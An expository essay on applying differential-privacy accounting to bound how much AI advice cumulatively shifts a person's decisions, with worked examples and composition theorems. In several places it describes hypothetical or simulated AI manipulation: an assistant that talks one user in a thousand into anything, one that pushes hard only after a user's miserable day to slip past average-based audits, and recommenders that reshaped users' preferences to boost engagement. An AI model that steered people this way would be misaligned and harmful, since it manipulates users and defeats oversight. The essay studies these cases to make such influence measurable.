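# Adding up small AI nudges: can privacy accounting bound the influence of AI advice on a person's decisions?

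## Privacy accounting and the question it raises about AI advice

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means for an analysis of personal data to protect the people in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published it in 2006. An organisation that repeatedly publishes statistics about the same people leaks a little about each of them every time. Theorems based on the definition combine limits on these small leaks into a guaranteed limit on the total, and keeping track of that total is called privacy accounting. People who take advice from an AI system seem to be in a similar position, since each suggestion shifts their choices slightly and there can be thousands of suggestions. If the theorems also applied to AI advice, an auditor who knew a limit on the influence of each suggestion could calculate a limit on their combined influence.

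Suppose a woman orders lunch through an app on each of 100 working days, and the app's AI assistant lists the meat-free dish first every time. With a neutral list, she would pick that dish half the time. Over the same months, she talks to an assistant about a job in another city. It makes 100 slightly favourable remarks about the job over many conversations, and then she decides once whether to take it. Without the remarks, her chance of accepting would also be 50%.

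Each listing and each remark is a nudge, meaning one AI suggestion, ordering or remark that slightly changes how likely a person is to choose an option. Suppose every nudge is just strong enough to raise a 50% chance to 51.25%. If each listing affects only that day's meal, she eats about 51 meat-free lunches instead of 50. But if all 100 remarks about the job stay with her and their effects add up in full, her chance of accepting it rises from 50% to 99.3%. These numbers are invented, and the effects of real remarks may well not add up this way. Still, a cap on each nudge is of little use for bounding the total influence unless we also know how the nudges combine.

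### Measuring a shift

Both percentages come from adding up log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The log-odds are about 1 at 73%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and −2.2 at 10%. Each nudge in the example adds 0.05, so one hundred of them add 5, and log-odds of 5 mean odds of about 148 to 1. However many nudges are added, the probability stays between 0% and 100%. A nudge also has less effect on a person who has nearly made up her mind. Adding 0.05 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability by 1.25 percentage points, but a 90% probability by only 0.44 points.

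Influence can then be defined exactly as the distance between the probabilities of a person's choices with the AI and those in a reference world, the situation used for comparison. In the example, the reference world has the same lunches and the same job offer but no nudges. Other reference worlds are possible and give different answers, and there are several ways to measure the distance.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event. It is 0.0125 for one lunch (0.5125 minus 0.5) and 0.493 for the job. Suppose an outsider sees only what the person chose and has to guess whether the nudges took place, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser is right with a probability of one half plus half the total variation distance, which is 50.6% for a single lunch and 74.7% for the job. Even after the 100 remarks, the guesser is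 often wrong, because a person who accepts the job might have accepted it anyway.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities in the two worlds, weighted by the probabilities in one of them. For one lunch, the log-ratio is ln(0.5125/0.5), about 0.0247, for the meat-free dish and ln(0.4875/0.5), about −0.0253, for the other dish. Weighting each log-ratio by the dish's probability with the AI gives 0.01265 minus 0.01234, or roughly 0.0003. The two terms almost cancel, so the result is much smaller than the nudge. Halving a small nudge cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The divergence also depends on which world's probabilities are used as weights. For the job, it is 0.65 using the world with the AI and 1.81 using the reference world, where turning the job down is still common.

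### What differential privacy promises

A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the idea. A researcher asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads, the respondent answers truthfully. On tails, the respondent flips again and lets the second flip decide the answer. People whose true answer is yes therefore say yes three times in four, while those whose true answer is no say yes one time in four. A yes shifts the odds that a person's true answer is yes by only a factor of three. Across a thousand responses, the researcher can still estimate the share of true yeses because the probabilities of the coin flips are known.

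Differential privacy demands a limit of this kind from any analysis. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, for instance with and without one person's medical history. Run the same randomised algorithm A on each. In the form given by Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, the algorithm is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

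P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) caps the natural logarithm of the ratio between an event's probabilities in the two cases. Delta (δ) is a small amount by which an event's probability may exceed the limit set by epsilon. The coin-flip survey has an epsilon of ln 3, about 1.1, and a delta of 0. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy but usually requires more noise, which makes the output less accurate.

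*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) explains that differential privacy has two parameters, epsilon and delta, because simpler measures fail in opposite directions. If delta is 0, a single output with a vanishingly small probability can dominate the analysis. If epsilon is 0, the definition reduces to total variation distance, which is barely affected by rare disasters. An algorithm that picks one person in a thousand at random and publishes that person's full file has a total variation distance of at most 0.001 for each person, yet it exposes someone every time. An AI assistant that picks one user in 1,000 at random, talks that user into anything it likes, and leaves the rest alone would also score at most 0.001 per user. Steinke suggests a delta of no more than about one in a million, while epsilon can be around 1.

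The definition already bounds one kind of influence. Cyffers describes it as limiting what can leak about one entry in the data through "its influence on the algorithm's output". *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), compares the real analysis with what it calls the opt-out scenario, in which the same analysis is run without one person's data. Epsilon limits how far the real analysis can differ from that scenario. It therefore limits only the difference that the person's own data makes, not everything an observer might learn. If a study finds that red wine raises the risk of a cancer, a friend who knows that John drinks red wine can infer that John's risk is higher, but the friend could have inferred this even if John had stayed out of the study.

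The lunch numbers also appear in the primer, where Nissim and colleagues tabulate how far an observer's belief about a person can rise because that person's record was in the data. With an epsilon of 0.05, a belief that would otherwise stand at 50% can reach at most 51.25%. The numbers match because evidence also moves a belief by adding to its log-odds. The correspondence is slightly looser for the person's own choices. Adding 0.05 to the log-odds changes the probability of either choice by a factor of at most e^0.05, about 1.051, whatever the starting point, so an epsilon of 0.05 always covers one nudge. Starting from exactly 50%, an epsilon of 0.0253 is enough.

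Differential privacy also holds whatever people later do with the output, as long as they do not go back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a paper on releasing private data, states that if an algorithm A satisfies the definition with some epsilon and delta, then so does any procedure B that works on A's output, with the same epsilon and delta. Suppose B rounds a published figure to the nearest ten. The event "the rounded figure is 40" is the same as the event "the published figure lay between 35 and 45", and the definition already covers every event about the published figure. If B involves randomness, the bound holds for each way the randomness could fall, and so it holds on average. In the same way, a bound on how far the assistant shifts a lunch order is also a bound on how far it shifts the kitchen's bill for that lunch, as long as the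 assistant does not affect the bill by some other route.

### Why privacy researchers needed totals

Steinke's motivating example is an employer that pays for staff health care and so receives summary counts, such as how many employees are being treated for cancer. Suppose the count is 12 on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and one new employee started on Tuesday. Neither count identifies anyone on its own, but together they give the employer strong reason to suspect that the new employee has cancer. Nissim and colleagues give a similar example of two professors who each publish the number of first-year students from families earning over $350,000. Alice reports 202 out of 3,005 in March, and Bob, who does not know of her article, reports 201 out of 3,004 in April. A student who reads both articles finds out who left in between and tells her classmates that his parents are probably rich, a leak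 that reviewing either article alone would not have caught.

The remedy is to add random noise to each count. If the professors had received noisy figures of 204 and 199, the difference would no longer have pointed to one student. But each further count about the same people still reveals a little more, and someone who collects enough counts can average much of the noise away. A data holder therefore needs a limit on the total privacy loss from all its releases. Composition theorems provide one, and the simplest adds up the epsilons of the individual releases.

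Epsilon then works as a budget. Nissim and colleagues describe an analyst with a privacy budget of 0.1 who runs one analysis at 0.01 and another at 0.02, leaving 0.07 for later work. When nothing is left, the analyst has to stop. Steinke adds that somebody must decide how to divide the budget, since making one result more accurate leaves less for the others. If each nudge has an epsilon of 0.05, plain addition gives a total of 5 for the 100 nudges from the assistant in the example. Nissim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that epsilon should be between about 1/1000 and 1. A total of 5 allows a choice to become up to 148 times as likely as it would have been, or as little as 1/148 as likely, which hardly restricts a decision that starts at 50%.

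### From records to advice

The proposed translation replaces the record in privacy accounting with the AI, the output with a person's choice, and the leak with a shift in the probability of that choice.

| Differential privacy | AI advice |
|---|---|
| One person's record | The AI |
| The data with and without the record | The world with the AI and the reference world |
| The algorithm that turns data into an output | The person who turns advice, and everything else she knows, into a choice |
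| The output | The choice, or the whole list of choices |
| The noise that a designer adds | The ordinary variability of the person's choices |
| A leak | A shift |
| The privacy budget | An influence budget |

Written out, the translated condition is that for every set S of choices,

P(choice in S, with the AI) ≤ e^ε × P(choice in S, in the reference world) + δ

and that the same holds with the two worlds swapped. One lunch satisfies it with an epsilon of 0.0253 and a delta of 0. The job decision, if the remarks add up in full, needs an epsilon of 4.31, because the chance of turning the job down falls from 50% to 0.67%, a factor of about 75. A more generous delta does not rescue the guarantee. With epsilon held to 1, delta would have to be 0.48, which is no longer a small allowance.

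The translated condition is less demanding than the original in one respect, because it compares a single pair of worlds, whereas a privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and so for every person at once. At first, the analogy looks weakest in how it treats noise. A privacy engineer chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly, so the value of epsilon follows from the design. Nobody designs how a person responds to a given nudge, so her epsilon has to come from measurement or from an assumption about how people respond. It also may not be finite. If she would never order the meat-free dish from a neutral list but sometimes does when it comes first, no finite epsilon covers the change unless delta is greater than zero.

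As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a theorem that extends the privacy results to influence. The translated condition applies a known definition to a new pair of worlds. Two works from 2026 come close to it using different approaches.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who in each round follows the AI's message with some probability and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. That probability is her reliance level, the fraction of her behaviour that currently follows the advice. (Oberman writes it as epsilon, but it is not the epsilon of differential privacy.) The reliance level also caps the total variation distance between a round with the advisor and a round without. Somebody who follows the app's list 2.5% of the time and otherwise chooses as before would order the meat-free dish on 51.25% of days, the same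 shift as in the lunch example. Oberman warns that a small cap on each step can still allow a large loss over a long relationship, and that reliance can grow with use. The bounds in the paper's main text come from the theory of Markov decision processes, which are models of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, and use no privacy composition theorem.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) define an explicit influence budget in their workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*. They measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy at every time step, and require the sum of those distances to stay within a budget B. They also cap the distance at any one step. They prove nothing about how the total follows from the size of individual nudges, and they don't link the budget to differential privacy. Their sum also counts a lasting nudge repeatedly, because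 the distance at each step includes the effects of earlier steps. If a remark at the first of 100 steps permanently moves a preference by 0.05, it adds 0.05 to the sum at every step, for a total of 5, whereas privacy-style accounting would count the remark once.

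## What influence must mean before it can be added up

Kanwal and Tran's proposed budget assigns a different amount of influence to the same remark than privacy-style accounting does, because the two measure different things. Anyone adding up influence therefore has to choose a distance and a reference world first. The privacy theorems work only with certain distances, but they don't restrict the choice of reference world.

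### Choosing a distance

Suppose one assistant raises the chance that its user picks an Italian restaurant over a Thai one from 50% to 60%. Another raises the chance that its user cashes in a pension early from 1% to 2%. Which assistant has more influence depends on the measure.

| Measure | Restaurant, 50% to 60% | Pension, 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence (weighted by the world with the AI) | 0.020 | 0.004 |
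| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Epsilon (with a delta of 0) | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Total variation distance is ten times larger for the restaurant. Out of 100 such users, ten more end up eating Italian, while only one more cashes in a pension. Epsilon is three times larger for the pension because it depends on ratios, and the chance of cashing in has doubled. (The restaurant's epsilon of 0.22 comes from the Thai place, whose chance fell from 50% to 40%.)

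These measures all summarize one random quantity. For a choice drawn at random from the world with the AI, it is the logarithm of the ratio of that choice's probability with the AI to its probability without it. Privacy researchers call this the privacy loss random variable, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses the term in this sense. For the pension, it is 0.69 two times in 100 and −0.01 the other 98 times. Its average is the KL divergence, and its largest absolute value is epsilon. Rényi divergence is a family of measures between those two. Near order 1 it equals the KL divergence, and as the order rises, large log-ratios count for more, until only the largest matters. In this example, the ranking of the two assistants flips between orders 6 and 7.

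Both rankings are valid. Someone worried about the Thai restaurant losing trade would count customers, while someone worried about rare, ruinous decisions would look at ratios. A change of one percentage point can still double the number of people who are ruined. But ratios can mislead too, because a move from one in a million to two in a million also has an epsilon of 0.69. Delta helps with such cases. With a delta of one in a million, that move needs no epsilon.

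An epsilon of 0.05 covers any single nudge in the lunch and job examples because a cap on log-odds shifts is automatically a cap on epsilon. Let p be the probability of an option in the reference world, and let the AI add s to its log-odds. The odds are then e^s times as large, and the new probability p′ is

p′ = p e^s / (1 − p + p e^s)

Dividing by the old probabilities gives the two ratios that matter:

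p′ / p = e^s / (1 − p + p e^s)

(1 − p′) / (1 − p) = 1 / (1 − p + p e^s)

1 − p + p e^s is a weighted average of 1 and e^s, so it lies between them. If s is positive, the first ratio is between 1 and e^s, and the second is between e^−s and 1. If s is negative, the inequalities reverse. So if s is always between −ε and ε, neither probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε, whatever the starting value of p.

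For choices among more than two options, David Durfee and Ryan Rogers introduced a condition called bounded range in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019). Applied to advice, it means that the AI shifts the log-odds between any two options by at most ε. The log-ratios of all the options then fit into an interval of width ε. The probabilities add up to 1 in both worlds, so they cannot all rise or all fall. The interval must therefore include zero, and no log-ratio can be larger than ε in size. The same limit holds for any group of options, because the group's combined ratio lies between the smallest and largest of its members' ratios.

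The implication is weaker in the other direction. An epsilon of 0.05 lets one probability rise by a factor of e^0.05 while another falls by the same factor, which together shift the log-odds by 0.10, as in a move from 48.75% to 51.25%. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, state the general rule that bounded range with some ε implies differential privacy with the same ε, but differential privacy with ε implies bounded range only with 2ε. If an analyst fixes all the queries in advance, their bound for the stricter condition, bounded range, allows about four times as many queries on the same privacy budget as the best bound for differential privacy in general.

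Bounded range also suits a common model of human choice. In a logit model, a person's probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its appeal. Privacy researchers use the same formula, which they call the exponential mechanism, to pick an output at random while favouring better ones. Suppose the assistant's comments add 0.03 to the meat-free dish's appeal, take 0.02 off the steak's and leave the soup's unchanged. However much the diner liked each dish beforehand, the log-odds between any two dishes shift by at most 0.05, the difference between the meat-free dish's change and the steak's. If the assistant praises every dish equally, the choice probabilities do not change.

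### Averages can hide influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner were interested in how far a digital platform can steer its users, and wanted a measure that regulators could use without first defining the platform's market. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

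Here U is the set of users and F is the set of actions open to the company, such as new ranking algorithms. User u's data point is z(u) under current conditions and would be z_f(u) if the company took action f. For each action, the formula averages the distances that users' data points would move, and its value is the largest of these averages.

Performative power takes each user's distance before averaging, so opposite movements don't cancel out. Suppose an AI moves half of its users from 50% to 70% and the other half from 50% to 30%. Users still split evenly between the two options overall, so sales figures would show no influence, but the average effect measured by total variation distance is 0.20. An AI that tailors its advice could easily push people in different directions. In a model where people adjust their behaviour to a company's classifier, Hardt and colleagues prove that a company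 has the most power when it can fully personalise its decisions.

Suppose the data point z(u) were the dish that a person actually orders. If she picks at random between two dishes, independently in the two worlds, the dishes differ half the time even if the AI has no effect on her. Hardt and colleagues avoid this when they apply their measure to content ranking by letting z(u) be the list of probabilities that a viewer consumes each item. They then add up the absolute differences in these probabilities between the two worlds, which gives twice the total variation distance.

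Performative power is an average over users, so it still does not guarantee a limit on the influence on each individual. Moving one user in 100 by 50 percentage points gives an average of 0.005, and so does moving every user by half a point. A guarantee modelled on privacy would have to cover the user who moves most. The definition also covers only one action at one point in time, and the paper has no rule for adding up a year of actions. Hardt and colleagues see the measure as a way to flag markets that deserve a closer look. They stress that power is different from harm, so high power alone does not show that users are worse off.

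Kanwal and Tran also take an average, but over what might happen to a single person. Write π for the AI's policy, π₀ for the baseline policy and θ_t for the person's state of preference at time t. Their budget is then

Σ over t of d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

The two E's are expectations, so d measures the distance between average preferences. Suppose an assistant flips a coin in January and spends the year turning its user into either a committed vegetarian or a meat-eater. On a scale from −1 to 1, her expected preference is 0, just as it would have been without the assistant. So d is 0 and the assistant uses none of its budget, although she is certain to end the year at one extreme.

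Switching from preferences to choices only partly solves this problem. Suppose the coin flip leaves her log-odds of ordering the meat-free dish at either +5 or −5. Her chance of ordering it on a given day is then 50%, the average of 99.3% and 0.7%, so a single lunch shows no influence either. The influence shows up over several lunches. The probability that she orders the same dish ten days running is about 93.5%, compared with 0.2% for someone who picks at random each day, so the total variation distance over the ten lunches is at least 0.93. An auditor has to look at the whole list of choices, or work out the distance separately for each course of action the assistant might have taken.

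The budget counts a lasting effect again at every step, so earlier remarks add more to the total. A lasting shift of 0.05 adds 5 if it happens at the first of 100 steps, but only 0.05 if it happens at the last. If the assistant makes one such remark at every step, the total is 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 252.5, even though the preference has moved by only 5. Kanwal and Tran describe their formalism as a sketch and leave the distance, the baseline and the size of B open, so a later version could fix both problems.

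Research on the side effects of AI systems has met a similar difficulty. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for rescuing a vase but penalized whenever the world differs from one in which it never acted. The penalty continues for as long as the vase stays unbroken, so the agent may rescue the vase, collect the reward and then dispose of it. An assistant with a summed influence budget would have a similar incentive to talk a user out of a decision it had helped her reach. The paper's remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from the current situation. Privacy accounting similarly compares the probabilities of the next choice in the two worlds, given the same earlier choices.

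### What the theorems require

Dong and colleagues describe composition as a game in which a bit, either 0 or 1, stays fixed throughout. In each round, an adversary who has seen all the earlier outputs chooses two neighbouring datasets, one for each value of the bit, and a randomised algorithm that respects the agreed cap. The algorithm runs on the dataset that matches the bit, and the adversary sees the output. A composition theorem limits how much the probability distribution of the adversary's complete record can differ between bit 0 and bit 1. In the case of advice, the bit determines whether the AI is present, each round is one of the person's choices, and the record is the list of those choices.

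For influence to be added up, a person's choices have to be random even given all her circumstances. Suppose a woman always turns a job down while its appeal is below 0.98 and always accepts it once the appeal is higher. The appeal starts at 0, and each favourable remark from the AI adds 0.05. The first 19 remarks have no effect on her decision. The twentieth raises the appeal from 0.95 to 1.00, and her chance of accepting jumps from 0% to 100%. An experimenter who tested only the first remark would have measured an epsilon of 0. For the twentieth, no finite epsilon is enough, and the total variation distance is 1. Measurements of the early remarks therefore cannot bound the effect of a later one.

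Some economic models assume that people behave this way. In the classifier model that Hardt and colleagues study, a person changes her behaviour only if the gain covers the cost, and then she changes it completely. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) say that such models produce sharp jumps that often do not match reality, and they point to an alternative in which people respond with some noise.

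Epsilon becomes finite again if her choice includes some noise. If the job's appeal varies by a random amount each time she considers it, drawn from the standard logistic distribution, she becomes a logit chooser, and each remark shifts her log-odds by exactly 0.05. With a tenth of the noise, the same remark shifts them by 0.5. The size of a nudge therefore depends on how settled the person's mind is as well as on what the AI tells her.

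The AI may be able to change how sensitive her choices are to an option's appeal. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose choices were four times as sensitive to appeal in one region of preference space as in another. Users who choose less randomly are easier to keep engaged, so the recommenders could increase engagement by steering users towards the regions where they were most predictable. A remark that shifts the log-odds of a choice by 0.05 in the noisier region would shift them by 0.20 in the other. A cap on epsilon measured before she moved from the first region to the second would then be too low by a factor of four.

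Variation between people cannot replace randomness within one person. Suppose each woman has a fixed threshold, but thresholds differ between women. A survey of thousands could show the same smooth curve as before, with acceptances rising from 50% to 51.25% after one remark. But for about one woman in 80, the remark turns a certain refusal into a certain acceptance. An epsilon calculated from the survey describes how well an outsider can guess the choice of someone drawn at random, but it does not limit the remark's effect on any one of these women.

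The reference world also has to stay the same from step to step. Suppose an auditor caps Monday's nudge relative to having no AI, and Tuesday's relative to a plain assistant that answers questions even-handedly. The sum of the two caps bounds the distance from a world with no AI on Monday and the plain assistant on Tuesday, but it doesn't bound the distance from two days without AI. A company that redefines its "plain assistant" with every software update creates the same problem over a longer period.

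Finally, a cap on epsilon has to hold after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose the employer phones for an answer one evening. The assistant doesn't try to sway the user unless she has had a miserable day at work, which happens one time in 100. Then it pushes hard enough to add 5 to her log-odds of accepting. The average push is only 0.05. Without the assistant, the chance that she has a miserable day and then accepts is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. With the assistant, it is 0.99%, almost double, whereas an epsilon of 0.05 would have allowed it to rise only to about 0.53%.

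With KL divergence and total variation distance, the step values can instead be averages over histories. They still add up to a valid bound, as long as the averages weight each history by how often it occurs in one of the two worlds. But the bound is then also an average. In this case the total variation distance is 0.005, and we can infer little from it about what happens to her after a miserable day.

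### Choosing a reference world

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who claims an AI influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?" They use an inaction policy as the baseline, under which the AI always does nothing. By their definition, an AI influences a person if it changes, in any way, the probabilities of the paths the person's cognitive state could take over time under inaction. That state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

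An influence budget relaxes this all-or-nothing definition by allowing a limited difference. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues also covers a budget of zero, where an AI tries to satisfy a person's current preferences at each moment but must leave the natural course of those preferences unchanged. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that counts as optimal.

The choice of reference world can greatly change the numbers. Suppose the woman with the job offer has a 70% chance of accepting after months of conversation with an assistant that favours the job. This percentage and the others below are invented.

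| Reference world | Her chance of accepting there | Total variation distance | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her views on the first day, frozen | 45% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| No AI, with her views free to drift | 50% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| A plain AI with no stake in her answer | 60% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Her views on the first day are the easiest of these to find out, because an auditor can ask her. But she might have warmed to the other city anyway, perhaps after visiting a friend there, and this comparison would attribute that change to the assistant. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for AI side effects, raises the same objection to starting-state baselines, because they count all natural change as a side effect. It instead runs the simulated world forward many times with and without the agent's actions and compares the two distributions. Nobody can rerun a woman's year without the assistant,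 so an auditor would have to compare groups of similar people or rely on a model.

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues try to handle natural drift with what they call safe shifts. Designers cannot list every harmful change in a person's preferences, but they can name a few changes they trust and flag any recommender that takes users far from them. One candidate is no change at all, and another is the way preferences would develop if the person could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody has data on people in that situation, so Carroll and colleagues approximate this natural drift with a recommender that shows items at random.

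The distance is the engagement value of the items a user picked, judged by her current preferences, minus their value judged by the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. In the simulation, one recommender used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise long-run engagement. Its items were worth 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their naturally drifted preferences. In effect, it had changed its users into people who liked what it showed them. When the designers added the two safe-shift scores to its training objective, the value by current preferences fell to 5.28, but the values by initial and naturally drifted preferences rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

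This shows that a comparison with natural drift can reveal steering that engagement figures don't, at least in a simulation where the experimenters know the true preferences. But the measure could not be used in a composition theorem, because it can take negative values, which a distance cannot. For the retrained recommender, the gap between current and initial preferences is 5.28 minus 6.21, or −0.93. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could easily replace theirs, and one based on choice probabilities would avoid this problem.

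Natural drift is also a doubtful ideal. If a user learns to manage her anxiety with the help of a therapy chatbot, her departure from natural drift counts as influence even if she is glad of the change. The 2024 paper makes a similar complaint about using natural preferences as the standard, because doing so means giving up any help an AI could offer in improving them.

Even "no AI" is an unclear baseline, because doing nothing can itself cause damage, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out. For a car on a winding road, a sensible baseline would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define that idea in a way that works for every task. An assistant could also cause harm by not answering when a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise warns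 that baselines built on inaction do not always represent safe policies. An AI can therefore stay close to such a baseline and still do harm. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, so it might be a human tutor in education and minimal intervention in another setting.

### Can a presentation be neutral?

A more general objection is that no reference world contains a choice free of influence. Without the AI, a menu app would still have to order the dishes somehow, whether by price, by name or by who paid for the top spot. Kanwal and Tran review research on how tools and media shape what people want, and conclude that systems that structure interaction are "never neutral". If they are right, measuring influence as the distance from an alphabetical menu arbitrarily treats alphabetical order as neutral. They add that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where a person's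 existing path already reflects addiction or discrimination.

In the lunch example, the measured influence depends on which menu is used for comparison. Suppose a menu has two dishes, and the diner orders the meat-free one 51.25% of the time when it is listed first and 48.75% of the time when it is listed second. If an assistant always lists it first, the total variation distance between the diner's choices with the assistant and with a randomly ordered menu is 0.0125. The distance is 0.025 if the comparison menu always lists the dish second, and zero if the comparison menu is alphabetical and that order also puts the dish first. The diner behaves the same way in all three comparisons. Even a randomly ordered menu, which may seem the fairest baseline, depends on someone's decision about which dishes to include.

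The mathematics compares two worlds, neither of which has to be neutral, so an auditor can compare two AIs with each other. Hardt and colleagues take a platform's current ranking as their reference and consider what would happen if it swapped the top two items. Carroll and colleagues simulate the same group of users under several recommenders and compare the results. A regulator could do the same with two copies of a careers assistant, one of which earns a commission from employers. This would measure the effect of the commission without requiring agreement on what neutral careers advice looks like.

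Such comparisons can also be linked. If every event's probability under assistant A is within a factor of e^0.05 of its probability under B, and B is equally close to C, then A is within a factor of e^0.10 of C. A regulator could therefore keep a group of assistants close to one another without calling any of them neutral.

The guarantee is only relative, though. Two assistants that both push the job until 99.3% of such users accept it have a distance of zero between them. If a regulator required every assistant to stay close to the most popular one, the company that makes that one could still push its users as hard as it liked.

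## Many separate choices, each nudged a little

The 100 lunches fit the privacy theorems much better than the job offer does, because the woman makes a new choice every day instead of deciding once. If we assume for now that a listing affects only that day's meal, each lunch is one round of the composition game. Her list of 100 orders is the record, and the theorems compare its probabilities with and without the assistant.

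Each nudge has an epsilon of at most 0.05. The total for all 100 is between about 1 and 5, depending on which theorem the auditor uses and how much she knows about the nudges.

### Multiplying the ratios

Write c₁, …, c_k for a list of k choices, P for probabilities with the AI and Q for probabilities in the reference world. The probability of the whole list is a product:

P(c₁, …, c_k) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(c_k | c₁, …, c_(k−1))

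Q splits up in the same way, so dividing one product by the other leaves k ratios, one for each choice given the choices before it. If no ratio exceeds e^ε, their product cannot exceed e^(kε). An event such as "more than 60 meat-free lunches" is a set of lists, and the limit still holds when the probabilities of those lists are added up. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction. The whole sequence therefore has an epsilon of at most kε, or 100 × 0.05 = 5 for the lunches.

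This is basic composition. Steinke proves it for algorithms that run independently of one another, so the earlier outputs drop out of the formula, but the same multiplication works with conditional probabilities. If the nudges differ in strength, the total epsilon is the sum of their individual epsilons.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) note in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that this sum cannot be lowered while delta stays at 0. Suppose each listing raised the woman's chance of ordering the meat-free dish from 48.75% to 51.25%, the largest change that an epsilon of 0.05 allows for either dish. She would then be e^5, or 148, times as likely to order it 100 days running with the assistant as without. But even with the assistant, this would happen only about once in 10^29 runs of 100 days. An auditor who sets delta slightly above 0 to ignore such rare events can use a much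 smaller total.

### Why extreme totals are rare

The log-ratio of a list of choices is the sum of the log-ratios of each choice. In the lunch example, where the listing raises the chance of a meat-free order from 50% to 51.25%, every meat-free order adds about 0.0247 to the sum and every other order subtracts about 0.0253. The woman orders the meat-free dish roughly half the time, so the additions and subtractions nearly cancel. After 100 lunches, the sum averages 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

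Something similar holds for any nudge that respects the cap. Let Z be the log-ratio of one choice, drawn from the world with the AI. It always lies between −ε and ε. It cannot equal ε every time, because the AI cannot make every option more likely. Steinke turns this observation into a bound on the average of Z. Since e^(−Z) is the ratio Q/P, its average under P is the sum of all the probabilities in Q, which is exactly 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, states that for any number t,

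E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t E[Z] + t²ε²/2)

Setting t to −1 makes the left side 1, so E[Z] can be at most ε²/2.

For an epsilon of 0.05, the average log-ratio per choice is thus at most 0.00125, a fortieth of the cap. Over 100 choices, the averages add up to at most 0.125. The random deviations around them partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of choices, to at most 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. A total of 5 would be almost ten standard deviations above the average.

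### Advanced and Rényi composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this cancellation into a theorem in 2010. Their result, advanced composition, states that k steps with an epsilon of ε each have, for any chosen delta, a total epsilon of at most

ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With 100 nudges of 0.05 and a delta of 0.00001, the first term is 2.40 and the second is 0.26, for a total of 2.66. The first term allows for chance deviations and grows as delta shrinks. The second covers the average log-ratios, which add up across nudges. It is about twice as large as it needs to be, because the theorem used a looser bound on the average than the ε²/2 that *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) supplied.

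Rényi divergence gives a neater proof and a slightly better total. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(c)^α Q(c)^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes c. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, shows that these divergences add up over steps. For two choices, the sum inside the logarithm is

Σ over c₁ of P(c₁)^α Q(c₁)^(1−α) × [Σ over c₂ of P(c₂ | c₁)^α Q(c₂ | c₁)^(1−α)]

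If the second choice has a divergence of at most r₂ after every possible first choice, the bracket is at most e^((α−1)r₂) for every c₁, so this factor can move outside the sum. The remaining sum involves only the first choice and is at most e^((α−1)r₁). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a combined divergence of at most r₁ + r₂. Repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of choices.

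Hoeffding's lemma also limits the divergence of a single nudge, to αε²/2. One hundred nudges of 0.05 therefore have a divergence of at most 0.125α. To get back to epsilon and delta, Mironov proves that a divergence of r at order α implies an epsilon of r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The auditor may choose whichever order gives the smallest result, which here is about 10.6:

0.125 × 10.6 + 11.5/9.6 ≈ 2.52

Choosing the best order for k equal nudges always gives kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

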